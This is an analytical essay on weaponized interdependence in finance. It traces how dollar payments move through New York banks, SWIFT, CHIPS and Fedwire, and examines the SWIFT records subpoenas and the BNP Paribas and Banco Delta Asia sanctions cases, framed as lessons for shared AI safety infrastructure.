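# Weaponized interdependence in finance and its lessons for shared AI safety infrastructure

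## How dollar payments cross borders and give states leverage

Weaponized interdependence is a state's use of its authority over the central points of a shared network to watch or coerce others who rely on it. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, with finance as their leading example. A bank sending dollars between two countries outside the United States usually depends on a few institutions in the United States and Belgium. Governments have used their authority over those institutions to trace money, shut out Iran's main banks and deter foreign companies from trade that is legal in their home countries.

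Similar bodies may come to exist for artificial intelligence. Governments and researchers have proposed registries of advanced chips and joint safety tests of AI models, and a country considering joining one has reason to ask whether the host government will use it against other members. Two claims depend on how money moves and need testing against the record of finance: that finance was never free of politics, and that shared AI safety infrastructure would be politicized too.

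### One payment from Istanbul to Mumbai

If an importer in Istanbul owes an exporter in Mumbai $1 million for cotton yarn, the payment will very probably pass through the United States, even though neither company is American and the yarn never goes there. A customer's dollar balance at a Turkish bank is a claim on that bank, which has to keep dollars of its own to honour it, usually at a large bank in New York. Bankers call this a correspondent account, which one bank holds at another so that it can make payments in a currency or country it cannot reach itself. If the Turkish bank has its account at New York bank A and the Indian bank has one at New York bank B, the payment passes from A to B.

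1. The importer instructs the Turkish bank, which takes $1 million from the importer's dollar balance, or the equivalent in lira.
2. The Turkish bank sends a payment instruction to bank A over SWIFT, the Belgium-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. The message gives the importer, the exporter, the exporter's bank and the amount. SWIFT itself moves no money.
3. Bank A checks the names against the US sanctions list and subtracts $1 million from the Turkish bank's account.
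4. Bank A pays bank B through one of two American settlement systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
5. Bank B runs its own check, adds $1 million to the Indian bank's account and notifies the Indian bank, again by SWIFT.
6. The Indian bank credits the exporter in dollars or rupees.

The dollars stay in New York, where the two foreign banks' balances have changed. Everything else was messages. The Turkish bank may instead send the customer's details straight to the Indian bank and ask bank A only to move the funds. If both foreign banks use the same New York bank, step 4 is unnecessary, because that bank can change two entries in its own books. Either way, an American bank handles the money.

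Step 4 is the core of dollar clearing, the settling of dollar payments between banks, which happens largely through accounts and systems in the United States. One of these systems, Fedwire, belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Services* page, it settles each payment individually, immediately and irrevocably for institutions that hold an account at a Federal Reserve Bank. When bank A pays bank B, the Fed lowers A's balance and raises B's. Another system, CHIPS, is privately run by The Clearing House, which Payments Dive (2026) describes as a bank-owned company. CHIPS reduces the cash banks need by offsetting payments against each other. If bank A owes bank B $1 million and bank B owes bank A $900,000, the system can offset the two debts so that bank A pays only the $100,000 difference. In 2023, each dollar that banks put into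 CHIPS supported $26 of payments, FF News reported.

CHIPS carried an average of 632,419 payments worth $2.014 trillion per business day in 2025, according to The Clearing House's *CHIPS® Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026), and the daily average rose to $2.213 trillion over the first 83 business days of 2026. The Clearing House (2025) reported that CHIPS processed 1.21 million payments worth $2.97 trillion on one day in November 2025, breaking a record for value set during the 2008 financial crisis. Fedwire is larger, with a daily average above $4.7 trillion in July 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services, which runs the system. Both systems' totals include payments between two American companies, so neither measures cross-border traffic alone. The yarn payment would be small on either system, since the average payment in 2025 was about $3.2 million on CHIPS and, according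 to PYMNTS's *Banks Turn $5.3 Million Wires Into Strategic Assets*, $5.3 million on Fedwire.

Very few banks are at the centre of the dollar payment system. CHIPS went from 52 participants in 2011 to 42 in 2025, perhaps because of mergers, while the number of payments it carried each day grew by about two-thirds. Fedwire has thousands of participants, but like CHIPS, it requires an account at the American central bank. It already runs 22 hours a day, and ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported plans to open it on Sundays and weekday holidays. Longer hours make Fedwire more convenient for a bank in Mumbai, whose working day starts when it is night in New York, and give that bank another reason not to look for an alternative.

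### Where a government can step in

A government with authority over one of these institutions can do some mixture of reading the payment, stopping it and punishing somebody for it.

| Place on the route | Read | Block | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, in Belgium | Its records name payers, payees and banks | An order to disconnect a bank takes away the usual channel for its instructions | Sanctions against SWIFT itself |
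| Banks A and B, in New York | Their books hold this payment and years of earlier ones | US law obliges them to freeze or refuse forbidden payments | Fines and criminal cases |
| CHIPS and Fedwire | Settlement records | A bank with no access, and no correspondent that has access, cannot settle | Penalties on the participating banks |
| The Turkish and Indian banks | Little, without help from Ankara or Delhi | Nothing directly | Loss of their accounts at banks A and B |

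Washington has the most leverage over banks A and B, where it can act without anyone else's consent. SWIFT, by contrast, answers first to Belgian and EU law. US officials do not have to check every payment themselves, because bank A pays the fine if it lets a forbidden transfer through, and so it hires staff and buys software to catch such transfers. The authorities can make this screening easier. When Fedwire moved to a new message format in 2025, Federal Reserve Financial Services promoted the richer data partly as a way to help banks comply with sanctions and money-laundering rules.

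The same $1 million payment also illustrates the difference between the two main kinds of sanction. Primary sanctions apply to persons and transactions under the sanctioning state's own jurisdiction. Suppose the exporter in Mumbai is on the list of persons and firms whose assets are blocked by OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions. The payment comes under American law because it goes through New York, and Bank A, an American company, may not pass it on. Bank A must hold the $1 million in a frozen account and report it to OFAC. The importer has paid and the exporter has received nothing, though neither has broken a law of their own country.

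The two companies then try again in rupees, and the Turkish bank pays from an account it holds in Mumbai. No American bank takes part, so primary sanctions do not reach the payment. The United States can still use secondary sanctions, which threaten foreigners with penalties for dealings outside the sanctioning state's jurisdiction. The US Treasury can warn the Turkish bank that it will lose its correspondent accounts in New York if it keeps serving this exporter. The bank would then have to choose between one exporter's business and the ability to make dollar payments for all its customers, and most banks quickly give up the exporter.

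The line between primary and secondary sanctions is unclear in practice, because a foreign bank that routes a forbidden payment through New York brings that payment under US jurisdiction. Farrell and Newman call the legal principles of exposure complex but don't explain them further. Their opening example concerns secondary sanctions. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States. France's finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet."

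### Why the traffic gathers at a few hubs

Farrell and Newman argue that companies built this system for their own profit and convenience, and that governments later discovered they could use it for foreign policy. That leaves the question of why thousands of separate business decisions led to the same few institutions.

Their answer comes from the study of networks. A network consists of nodes (here, banks) and the ties between them, and a node's degree is the number of ties it has. Real networks tend to be very unequal, with a few nodes of enormous degree, the hubs, and a great many that have hardly any ties. One well-known explanation is preferential attachment. In the model that the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, newcomers join one at a time, and the chance that a newcomer ties itself to node *i* is

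*p*(*i*) = *k*(*i*) / Σ*k*(*j*),

where *k*(*i*) is the degree of node *i* and the sum runs over all the nodes. A bank with 100 correspondents is then twenty times as likely to win the next one as a bank with five, and winning it improves the odds for the one after. Small early leads grow into very large ones. Statisticians argue about which curve best fits real networks, and Farrell and Newman sensibly decline to care: for their purpose it is enough that the distribution is lopsided.

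Other forces also favor hubs. One is network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more users join. A messaging system that reaches 11,000 institutions, as SWIFT did by 2016, is worth far more to the Turkish bank than a better-designed one that reaches 50. Hubs also reduce the number of relationships banks need. If 1,000 banks all held direct accounts with one another, they would need 499,500 relationships, but with a single hub they need only 1,000. Central institutions also handle more traffic and learn from it, which attracts others who want to benefit from their knowledge.

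After that, users find it hard to leave. The Turkish bank could move to a rival system, but moving only helps if the Indian bank and everyone else the Turkish bank deals with move too. A rival therefore has to be better and also persuade many users to switch together. The resulting hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States, partly because American and other Western firms dominated the relevant technology during the latest wave of globalization.

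Farrell and Newman say they build on the British scholar Susan Strange's notion of structural power. Strange argued that a state can get its way by pressing another state directly, or by shaping the structures, including finance, within which all the others have to operate. Farrell and Newman narrow this to something an investigator can check by asking which node the traffic passes through, which government's law applies to that node, and whether that government has an office that can give it orders.

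### Watching, cutting off, and what each requires

A state with authority over a hub gains two advantages. The first is information, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one observer could see everybody. The state can use records that private firms already collect to see who pays whom, including payments between two foreign countries that its spies might have missed. The second, the chokepoint effect, is the power to deny or penalize others' use of the hub.

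Both have precedents. The historian Harold James has described how Britain's central place in trade, finance and insurance before 1914 gave its military planners an unusual view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them. Nicholas Lambert found that Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of world trade and detailed plans to use it against its enemies' economies. Germany saw the danger in British control of undersea telegraph cables and, as Heidi Tworek has shown, put its effort into wireless.

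Farrell and Newman set two conditions for a state to use a hub as leverage. First, it needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and if the hubs are spread across several jurisdictions, the states concerned have to act together. Second, it needs a law that permits the order and an agency competent to issue it, with no prohibition or powerful domestic lobby in the way. A state may have institutions that can use the hub for surveillance but none that can cut others off from it, or the reverse.

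"Weaponized Interdependence" uses the European Union as an example of a power that hosted a financial hub but lacked the institutions to exploit it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the EU had no equivalent of OFAC, the US sanctions office, and its authority over finance was fragmented. It therefore acted against SWIFT users only when its member states agreed on formal sanctions, under pressure from the United States. The United States had the necessary institutions but did not host SWIFT, so the paper predicts that Washington and its allies could both monitor financial messages and cut users off, as long as they agreed.

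This differs from two more familiar kinds of economic pressure, in which a country with a large market threatens to close it, or a country that is another's only supplier threatens to stop selling. In the yarn payment, Turkey and India are not buying anything from the United States, and American pressure affects their dealings with each other. Farrell and Newman argue that without the hub, Washington and Brussels could only have refused their own business to a target, which could have found other partners.

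### The internet as the contrast case

Farrell and Newman's other case is the internet, which its designers conceived as a distributed network where no node mattered more than any other and traffic could route around a blockage. In the early 1990s, activists expected it to escape state control altogether.

The internet still developed hubs. About 97 percent of intercontinental traffic travels over roughly 300 undersea cables, and when a ship's anchor cut two of them off Egypt in 2008, much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down. A few American companies came to hold a huge share of the world's data. Farrell and Newman also repeat an estimate that 70 percent of global web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. That estimate is somewhat doubtful, because the title of the magazine article they cite attributes the figure to all of Loudoun County.

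The United States conducted surveillance on a very large scale. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration began a programme called STELLARWIND, which the Justice Department's own lawyers eventually found to be illegal. Other programmes replaced it. Under PRISM, the government could compel technology companies to hand over records on foreigners. It also had telecommunications companies such as AT&T copy data from the internet's main lines, which it called upstream collection, and it tapped exchange points and the stations where undersea cables come ashore. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, described the advantage: "This is a home game for us." European governments also spied, but they lacked the hubs, so they gathered less and relied on the United States to share intelligence. The documents that the contractor Edward Snowden released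 in 2013 led to reforms that limited access to Americans' data more than to anyone else's.

Farrell and Newman argued that the United States lacked the institutions to cut countries off from the internet. No agency could order internet companies to exclude a foreign firm the way the Treasury could order New York banks to. Farrell and Newman traced this to choices made in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration wanted online business to regulate itself. A 1996 law shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. The government also handed the administration of domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit corporation, though it kept an implicit veto until 2016.

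That is only part of their explanation, and it fits a little awkwardly with the rest. They also say that successive administrations believed an open internet served American interests and companies, and that Washington wrote exceptions into its sanctions so that technology firms could keep serving people in Iran. Those exceptions imply that Washington had the power to cut off service and chose not to use it, so its restraint was partly a policy that a later administration could reverse without building anything new. In 2018, Washington moved to exclude the Chinese equipment maker ZTE from global supply chains. That case concerned hardware rather than internet traffic, but it suggests that the United States did have institutions for cutting off a technology company. The evidence that Washington monitored internet traffic is much firmer than the evidence about why it did not cut off access.

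### The liberal view, and how far the theory reaches

Farrell and Newman were arguing against a school of thought that had long seen interdependence as a restraint on power. Its best-known statement is *Power and Interdependence*, by the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye. Keohane and Nye knew that a country relying on one supplier was vulnerable, but they stressed that vulnerability tended to be mutual, so a state that used its economic ties as a weapon would hurt itself. They granted that the United States looked like a hub at first glance, but thought there were several possible hubs and that the network would become less lopsided as its gaps filled in. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, described a web in which many paths join any two points. She saw power in this web more as "power with" others, the ability to bring the right partners together, than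 as "power over" them.

In his introduction to the essay collection *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), Daniel Drezner gives a less flattering reason for the optimism. Scholars knew that networks could favour one country, but most were comfortable with this because that country was the United States. Slaughter herself wrote in 2009 that the state with the most connections would be the central player, and she saw this as an American advantage.

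Farrell and Newman reply that the gaps did not fill in. Studies of trade and banking find the United States and Britain exceptionally well connected, and the mechanisms that produce hubs keep reinforcing them. Drezner cites research that found the United States even more central to capital markets after the 2008 crisis, although the crisis began there. The CHIPS figures show similar concentration in one important network, with more traffic passing through fewer participants.

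Farrell and Newman disagree with Keohane and Nye partly about time. Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and they accept that users will leave once the drawbacks of staying outweigh the benefits, so Keohane and Nye could be right over fifty years but wrong over fifteen. The rest of the disagreement is about which networks one has in mind. Farrell and Newman describe their two histories as a test of plausibility, and both concern networks that had already formed hubs, so they show what a state can do with a hub but give little evidence of how common hubs are. Farrell and Newman themselves exclude some markets, such as oil, which has enough buyers and sellers that no single point controls it.

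Drezner raises that question of scope most forcefully. The word "weaponized" had become fashionable by 2020, and he warns that people were applying it to anything they disliked. American officials feared that China would exploit its central place in medical supply chains during the COVID-19 pandemic, but those fears proved exaggerated. In 2010 China withheld rare-earth exports from Japan, apparently with success, but doing so weakened its own leverage in the longer term.

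Drezner also distinguishes how often states try coercion from how often it works. A state that controls a hub needs fewer allies and has less reason to worry that a rival will rescue the target, so it will try coercion more often, against friends as well as enemies. Farrell and Newman are more cautious about acting alone, and doubted that Washington could easily have gotten SWIFT to act against united European opposition. Whether the target gives in depends on the same things as with any sanction, such as how clear the demand is and whether the two sides expect further conflict. When Drezner wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran or Venezuela, while its secondary sanctions had worked on European allies. He allows one possible exception for the panopticon effect, since better information may let a government target its coercion more precisely.

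Targets also adapt, and many attempts fail because the target anticipated them. Drezner thinks a hub is most useful to a state when nobody, including that state, has yet thought of it as a weapon. The United States was central to capital markets long before financial sanctions became popular. Treasury officials resisted the first steps toward sanctions as counterproductive, and were later surprised by how effective they were. By then, foreign banks had joined the financial networks without much worry, partly because companies and cooperatives had largely built them. Other countries are warier of joining when a government is visibly in charge from the start, as with Russia's gas pipelines, and Drezner finds few successful cases of weaponized interdependence in energy and transport.

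## SWIFT's neutrality and the US search of its records

Drezner suggested that foreign banks joined the financial networks without much worry because companies and cooperatives had largely built them. Banks founded SWIFT, the obvious example, and still own it. They put its headquarters near Brussels so that neither New York nor London would have it. The US Treasury still obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001. That looks like good evidence that finance was never free of politics, but its strength depends on whether SWIFT's neutrality was supposed to mean neutral aims, neutral management, or freedom from any one state's law.

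### A common system instead of a competitor's

Before SWIFT, banks sent each other payment instructions by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. One cross-border payment could take more than ten messages. Clerks wrote the messages without a standard format and calculated each one's security code by hand from printed tables. By the late 1960s, international business was growing too fast for telex to handle, and several groups of banks began designing computer networks to replace it.

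In the usual story, which Farrell and Newman also tell, the banks joined forces because they feared having to depend on MARTI, a messaging system that their competitor First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was building. In 1975, First National City gave its correspondent banks until 31 March to adopt the MARTI format and warned that it would send back instructions in any other form. A European bank that complied would have had to rebuild its back office around one American correspondent, and the next correspondent could then have demanded a different format.

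The economic historian Catherine Schenk went through the archives of Midland Bank and several central banks and found much less fear in them. Schenk (2024) points out in *Moving Money* that bankers were already working on at least three European networks in 1969, and that 168 banks, including First National City, had paid to join SWIFT by 1973. SWIFT's board first remarked on MARTI in April 1975, when an American member said MARTI would lapse as SWIFT came into service. Schenk thinks SWIFT's slow progress prompted the competition from MARTI, not the other way round.

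She is probably right about the founding, since the plans are older than MARTI. She allows that the ultimatum may have helped SWIFT recruit members, but it is hard to say how much. Counts of the early membership range from her 168 to 239, and SWIFT had 270 members at the end of 1975, so about 30 to 100 banks joined in between. Either way, the founders' aims were commercial. They wanted cheaper payments and a standard that no single bank owned. National feeling played a part, because European bankers worried about the size of their American competitors, but no government asked for SWIFT.

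### Governments outside the door

Consultants looked for a base for SWIFT that would avoid a choice between New York and London. They first favoured Amsterdam, then settled on Brussels for its legal and tax advantages and its stable "social climate." On 3 May 1973 the banks set SWIFT up as a cooperative under Belgian law, with the members as shareholders. Its first chairman was Johannes Kraa, a Dutch banker who had argued for a network that the banks would own jointly.

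Some central banks wanted a say too. In 1970, a lawyer at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had urged central banks to lead any such project, and the Banque de France and the National Bank of Belgium also wanted action. The Bank of England, which was influential because London had the largest foreign exchange market, was content to leave the project to the commercial banks. When the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, the central banks' organisation, asked for a seat on the project's steering committee, the commercial banks refused. According to Schenk, they offered central banks membership on the same terms as everyone else.

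Some of SWIFT's planners had wanted it to clear payments as well as carry messages, which would have directly affected national payment systems. Once they dropped that idea, the commercial banks could reasonably argue that central banks had no special interest in what was only a better telex. Most central bankers came to agree. They worried about whether money would arrive, especially after the German bank Herstatt collapsed in 1974 and left banks in New York short of funds.

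In 1977 a working party of central bankers considered monitoring SWIFT to collect statistics. It concluded that they probably would not wish to, because the figures would be incomplete and monitoring might put commercial banks off using the system. Public officials thus turned down the possibility that Farrell and Newman would later call the panopticon effect. The central banks of the main industrial countries negotiated formal oversight of SWIFT only about twenty years after it began operating, and even then their main instrument was "moral suasion."

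### The 1997 finding and the cost of staying out

Because banks governed SWIFT, they decided who else could join. Members voted to keep fund managers out for years before admitting them in 1992. SWIFT also turned away La Poste, the French post office, because it was not a regular bank, although it ran a banking business. La Poste complained in 1996 to the European Commission, which opened formal proceedings in March 1997. The Commission held that SWIFT had a monopoly over international payment messages, that its admission rules were unjustified, and that refusing an institution access effectively shut it out of the market for international transfers.

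SWIFT disputed this but promised to admit any institution that met the European criteria for joining a domestic payment system. In October 1997 the Commission suspended its action. Farrell and Newman describe the outcome as a ruling that turned SWIFT into something close to a public utility. The case ended in a promise rather than a ruling, but the practical effect was the same, because SWIFT had to admit eligible institutions.

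Farrell and Newman argue that the institutions that joined as a result deepened everyone's dependence on the network. SWIFT was already growing strongly, however. It had about 3,500 members at the end of 1992, well before the case, and 7,527 users in 200 countries by 2003. The Commission's intervention probably mattered mostly at the margin, by removing a reason for excluded institutions to build an alternative. It also documented how valuable access was. If refusing a bank access shuts it out of international payments, so does taking access away, as the European Union did to sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012.

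### How the subpoenas worked

SWIFT's managers first had to think hard about governments reading their traffic in 1992, when the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets policy against money laundering, approached them about drug money. They refused to disclose the contents of messages and said investigators should go to the banks, which became SWIFT's formal policy in 1993. But they agreed to change the message format so that a field identifying the originator of a payment was compulsory, and the system rejected any message that left it out. This made the messages more useful to anyone who might read them later.

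After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury asked SWIFT for data, and SWIFT refused, citing its policy. The Treasury then issued subpoenas. SWIFT had its headquarters in Belgium, but this did not protect it. It had operating centres in both Europe and the United States, and the US centre could hold messages about payments between two European banks. SWIFT complied, and its lawyers negotiated the terms.

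Under the Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, SWIFT handed over sets of message records, which went into a database in the United States. American analysts searched the database for transactions by people they suspected of terrorism. If they had suspected the yarn exporter in Mumbai, they could have used the exporter's name to find the importer in Istanbul, the banks on both sides and the amount of each payment, without asking anybody in Turkey or India.

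Much of the dispute since then has arisen because defenders focus on how the records were searched, while critics focus on the handover, which also gave a foreign government the records of people whom nobody suspected. The Center for Effective Government, an American watchdog group, reported the Treasury's account of the search safeguards in 2006. According to the Treasury, an outside auditing firm checked that searches rested on valid intelligence leads, analysts had to document the intelligence behind each search, and SWIFT's representatives could sit alongside the analysts and block a search. The Center was not reassured, given the Bush administration's habit of getting around congressional oversight. It also described the arrangement for SWIFT's representatives as recent, so that check may not have existed in the programme's early years.

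SWIFT's customers and almost everyone else outside the programme were unaware of it until 23 June 2006, when the *New York Times* and other American newspapers published the story. The Vindicator's *U.S. government accesses international bank files* summarized their accounts, according to which the CIA ran the programme. The White House defended it as a legal way to cut off terrorists' money, and the president rebuked the *Times*. Within days it emerged that Belgium's central bank had known since 2002.

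### The case in law and the case on the merits

European objections were mainly legal. Privacy International's *Pulling a Swift one* reported the Belgian government's concern that the Americans had accessed the data without a Belgian judge's authorization. In September 2006 Belgium's privacy commission concluded in an advisory report that SWIFT had not fully complied with Belgian and EU data protection law, and a group of European privacy regulators agreed in November.

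SWIFT replied that it had to obey a binding subpoena, that it had negotiated strong limits, and that it only carried data and so did not have the responsibilities of a data processor. It said it was caught between Belgian privacy law and American counter-terrorism law. That was a fair description, though SWIFT had put itself in that position by keeping European records in the United States. According to SWIFT, the Belgian public prosecutor declined to take legal action in December 2006. Two years later, after long discussions with SWIFT, the privacy commission issued a binding decision that reversed much of its first opinion.

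In October 2006 Byron Calame, the *New York Times* public editor, whose job was to judge the paper's conduct, changed his mind and wrote that the programme should have stayed secret. He argued that it appeared to be legal in the United States and that there was no evidence that anyone had misused private data. The legal point is reasonable but covers only American law. The absence of evidence is weaker support, since the programme had been public for only four months and the records of its searches were still secret.

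A better argument for the programme was that terrorists who move money between countries leave traces that no single bank can see, and a list of their payments can show investigators people they have never heard of. The subpoenas could also have been broader. Lázaro Campos, SWIFT's chief executive at the time, said the terms ruled out using the data for economic espionage or to investigate tax evasion. If he was right, SWIFT had secretly negotiated stricter limits than the law required the Treasury to accept, and some limits were in place before newspapers revealed the programme.

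### European records move out of reach

SWIFT's most consequential response was its 2007 decision to split its network into two zones. It would store messages within Europe only at its European centres, and all other messages at centres in both Europe and the United States. The new arrangement was working by January 2010, and from then on an American subpoena could not reach a payment message from, say, Paris to Milan.

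The Treasury still wanted those records, and now it needed Europe's consent. EU ministers approved an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before the Treaty of Lisbon came into force and gave the European Parliament a vote on such matters. The timing did not endear the deal to members of the Parliament, who refused their consent in February 2010. For about six months no agreement covered the transfer. The two sides negotiated a new one, which entered into force on 1 August 2010. It kept the subpoenas' restriction to terrorism and its financing, and it also laid down that:

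- The Treasury may not mine the data for patterns.
- Europol, the EU's police agency, reviews American requests for data.
- A representative of the EU works in the United States and monitors how officials handle the data.
- Rules govern how long the data may be kept and when officials must delete it, and European citizens have a right of redress.
- Joint teams review the agreement regularly. They include the European Commission, the Treasury and representatives of two national data protection authorities, and may include people with judicial experience.

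Washington had already accepted some outside scrutiny. In 2007 the Treasury gave the EU written commitments about the data, and the following year the French judge Jean-Louis Bruguière checked whether it was keeping them. Based on his report, the Commission announced in February 2009 that the Treasury had respected the safeguards from the outset, including the rule that the data be used only against terrorism, and that the programme had been of significant value, notably in Europe.

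The reviews under the agreement have been favourable too. *Evaluation of the EU-US Agreement on Tracing Terrorist Financing* (Wahl, 2019) reports the benefits claimed around the fifth review, chiefly that police forces receive timely and reliable information about suspected terrorists and their support networks. The European Commission adopted the sixth review, which covers December 2018 to November 2021, in November 2022. According to Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement*, the programme supplied more than 58,000 leads over those three years, which helped EU countries advance investigations, including some into attacks in the EU.

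That is around 50 leads a day, which suggests that Europe also benefits from the programme. The figure does not show how many investigations would have failed without the leads, since a lead may be anything from a suspect's unknown accomplice to a payment the police had already found. The Commission also relied on information from the Treasury, which runs the programme, and Europol, a police agency with an interest in the leads. The Commission itself is reviewing an agreement that the EU signed. The data protection authorities on the review team have the least reason to favour the programme. "Broadly satisfied" seems a believable verdict on whether officials followed the rules, but a much less convincing one on whether the results justify collecting the data.

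### Which neutrality SWIFT had

SWIFT's claim to neutrality is strongest on intent. Its founders wanted an efficient service and had no foreign policy, and its managers kept governments away from the messages for as long as they could. The subpoenas did not change those aims, since people can obey an order without sharing its purpose. But SWIFT's public position did shift. Its 2006 statement, *Says no evidence of abuse of private data is a key reason*, called its compliance compulsory and added that it "saves lives." The second claim defends the US programme, which a strictly neutral carrier would not have done.

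SWIFT's governance was formally neutral between states from 1973, because no government had special rights in it, but it was less neutral between users. European banks were prominent in the early membership, an American did not chair the board until 1984, and the members excluded competing institutions until they gave way in the 1990s. None of this made much difference in 2001. The Treasury did not need a seat on the board, and the members learned what SWIFT had done from the newspapers.

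SWIFT was never under a neutral jurisdiction. It was founded as a Belgian company, subject to European competition law. SWIFT used that law in the 1970s against state telephone monopolies that wanted to charge it by volume, and La Poste later used it against SWIFT. Schenk lists New York among SWIFT's first computing centres, so American law also applied to it early on. The people who chose Brussels as a compromise between two financial centres may have mistaken it for independence from both.

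The claim that finance was never depoliticized is right about the law but misleading about most of SWIFT's first three decades. A banker deciding whether to join in 1985 would have wanted to know if a government was reading the messages, and as far as the public record shows, none was. (Schenk notes reports that American authorities also subpoenaed SWIFT data before 2001, which would shorten this quiet period.) Central bankers showed real restraint when they declined to monitor the system in 1977, as did the American government when it approached SWIFT in the 1990s and did not force the issue. But only restraint protected the messages, and when Washington's priorities changed in 2001, it could obtain records with a subpoena, without a new treaty or institution.

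The 2010 agreement replaced this with jurisdiction shared by the United States and the European Union. Europe got its conditions because the records had moved to where it could refuse access, and the European Parliament had shown that it would. Turkey and India have no similar power to refuse. The yarn importer's bank still sends its instruction to New York, the message still travels in SWIFT's global zone, and neither country has a place on the team that reviews the searches.

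## Banco Delta Asia, BNP Paribas and the reach of dollar clearing

The SWIFT subpoenas let the US Treasury read foreigners' payments. Authority over banks in New York also lets American officials cut off access to dollar clearing and punish people abroad for having used it. Two cases made bankers elsewhere afraid of this power. In 2005 the Treasury labelled the small Macau bank Banco Delta Asia a money-laundering concern, and its foreign partners cut ties long before any law required it. In 2014 BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving dollars on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

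### How a foreign bank breaks American law from abroad

Suppose again that OFAC has blocked the yarn exporter in Mumbai, but bank A in New York overlooks the name and passes on the $1 million. Bank A has broken American law. The American authorities also hold the Turkish bank liable, although it acted in Istanbul under Turkish law.

Their argument starts from OFAC's rules, which forbid dealings in a blocked person's property if a US person carries them out, or if they take place in or pass through the United States. When bank A changes the balances on its books, it carries out a transaction in the United States, whatever its customers' nationality. A September 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq explains that a foreigner who causes a US person to process a forbidden payment also violates the rules. The Turkish bank did so when it sent the instruction, even if none of its staff had ever been to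 New York.

Civil liability is strict, so OFAC does not have to show that the Turkish bank knew who the exporter was. The maximum penalty for most violations is the greater of $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, here $2 million. OFAC has ten years to bring a case.

All of this depends on an American bank handling the money. It is difficult to avoid New York when the payer and payee use different banks, but two customers of the same Turkish bank can pay each other in dollars without going through New York. A 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Mint therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes every dollar transaction as ultimately clearing through an American lender.

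### What BNP Paribas admitted

BNP Paribas processed billions of dollars through the American financial system between 2004 and 2012 for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities under US sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Violate U.S. Economic Sanctions*. The payments went through the bank's own New York office, AP reported. Sources told Bloomberg that investigators suspected the bank of hiding about $30 billion in transactions (*BNP Paribas to Pay $8.8B in Sanctions Probe Plea Deal*).

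In the summer of 2014, the bank pleaded guilty in New York state court to falsifying business records and in federal court to conspiring to violate the two statutes behind the sanctions. It had to forfeit more than $8.8 billion and pay a $140 million fine, about $8.97 billion in all. According to a law firm's summary, *BNP Paribas to Plead Guilty and Pay $8.9 Billion*, $2.24 billion was for New York State's financial regulator, and the case had begun with a whistle-blower's tip to the Manhattan district attorney.

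The regulator also made the bank part with its chief operating officer and other employees, and suspend some of its dollar clearing through New York for a year. The suspension may have frightened other banks more than the fine did. A bank can pay even a huge fine out of profits, but a bank that finances international trade will lose the customers who need dollars if it cannot clear them. BNP Paribas kept most of its access to dollar clearing, so the penalty demonstrated the regulator's power without destroying the bank.

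Prosecutors intended the case to send a message to other financial institutions, according to Smith (2014) in *BNP Paribas agrees to pay nearly $9 billion to settle sanctions violations*. It was the first time a global bank had pleaded guilty to large-scale violations of US sanctions. CU Times' *French Bank Agrees to Record US Penalty* (2014) cites an American official's reasoning that the bank's dollar clearing gave its sanctioned clients illegal access to the US financial system. On this view the clearing itself was the offence, even though the clients' trade had nothing to do with America.

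BNP Paribas was an easy test of jurisdiction, though, because it had an office in New York and falsified records. A foreign bank that has no American office and has concealed nothing can still be liable for a payment that passes through its American correspondent bank, but the argument for jurisdiction then has to rest on the clearing alone.

### A finding against a small bank in Macau

The Treasury had already shown that it could isolate a bank without charging it with anything. It does this through its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

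FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary Money Laundering Concern* (2005) describes the procedure for such findings. After consulting the secretary of state and the attorney general, FinCEN decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to consider a foreign bank a "primary money laundering concern." It can also make this finding about a whole country, a class of transactions or a type of account. For a bank, FinCEN considers how much the bank contributes to money laundering, how much legitimate business the bank does, and whether a finding would be enough to deal with the problem.

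FinCEN can then choose among five "special measures." Four make American banks keep or report more information. The fifth forbids them to hold correspondent accounts for the target, or sets conditions on those accounts. FinCEN can impose the fifth only through a formal regulation, and it must first consider whether other countries have acted, what the measure would cost American banks, how it would affect the payment system and legitimate business, and how it would serve national security and foreign policy. If the target goes to court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone.

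The fifth measure formally binds only American institutions, but the regulation that FinCEN eventually issued also required them to ensure that no other foreign bank used its New York account to serve Banco Delta Asia. A bank in Singapore that handled Banco Delta Asia's payments through New York would have risked losing its own account there. The prohibition therefore reached foreign banks through the correspondent network without the United States having to claim authority over them.

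Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, with about 340 employees and eight branches. FinCEN accused it of serving North Korean government agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, and of taking a fee to let them use the banking system with little oversight. It also alleged that senior bank officials had agreed to accept counterfeit American currency and put it into circulation. FinCEN wanted the finding to influence more than American banks. It wrote that it hoped to bring the conduct to the attention of the international financial community and further limit the bank's usefulness to criminals.

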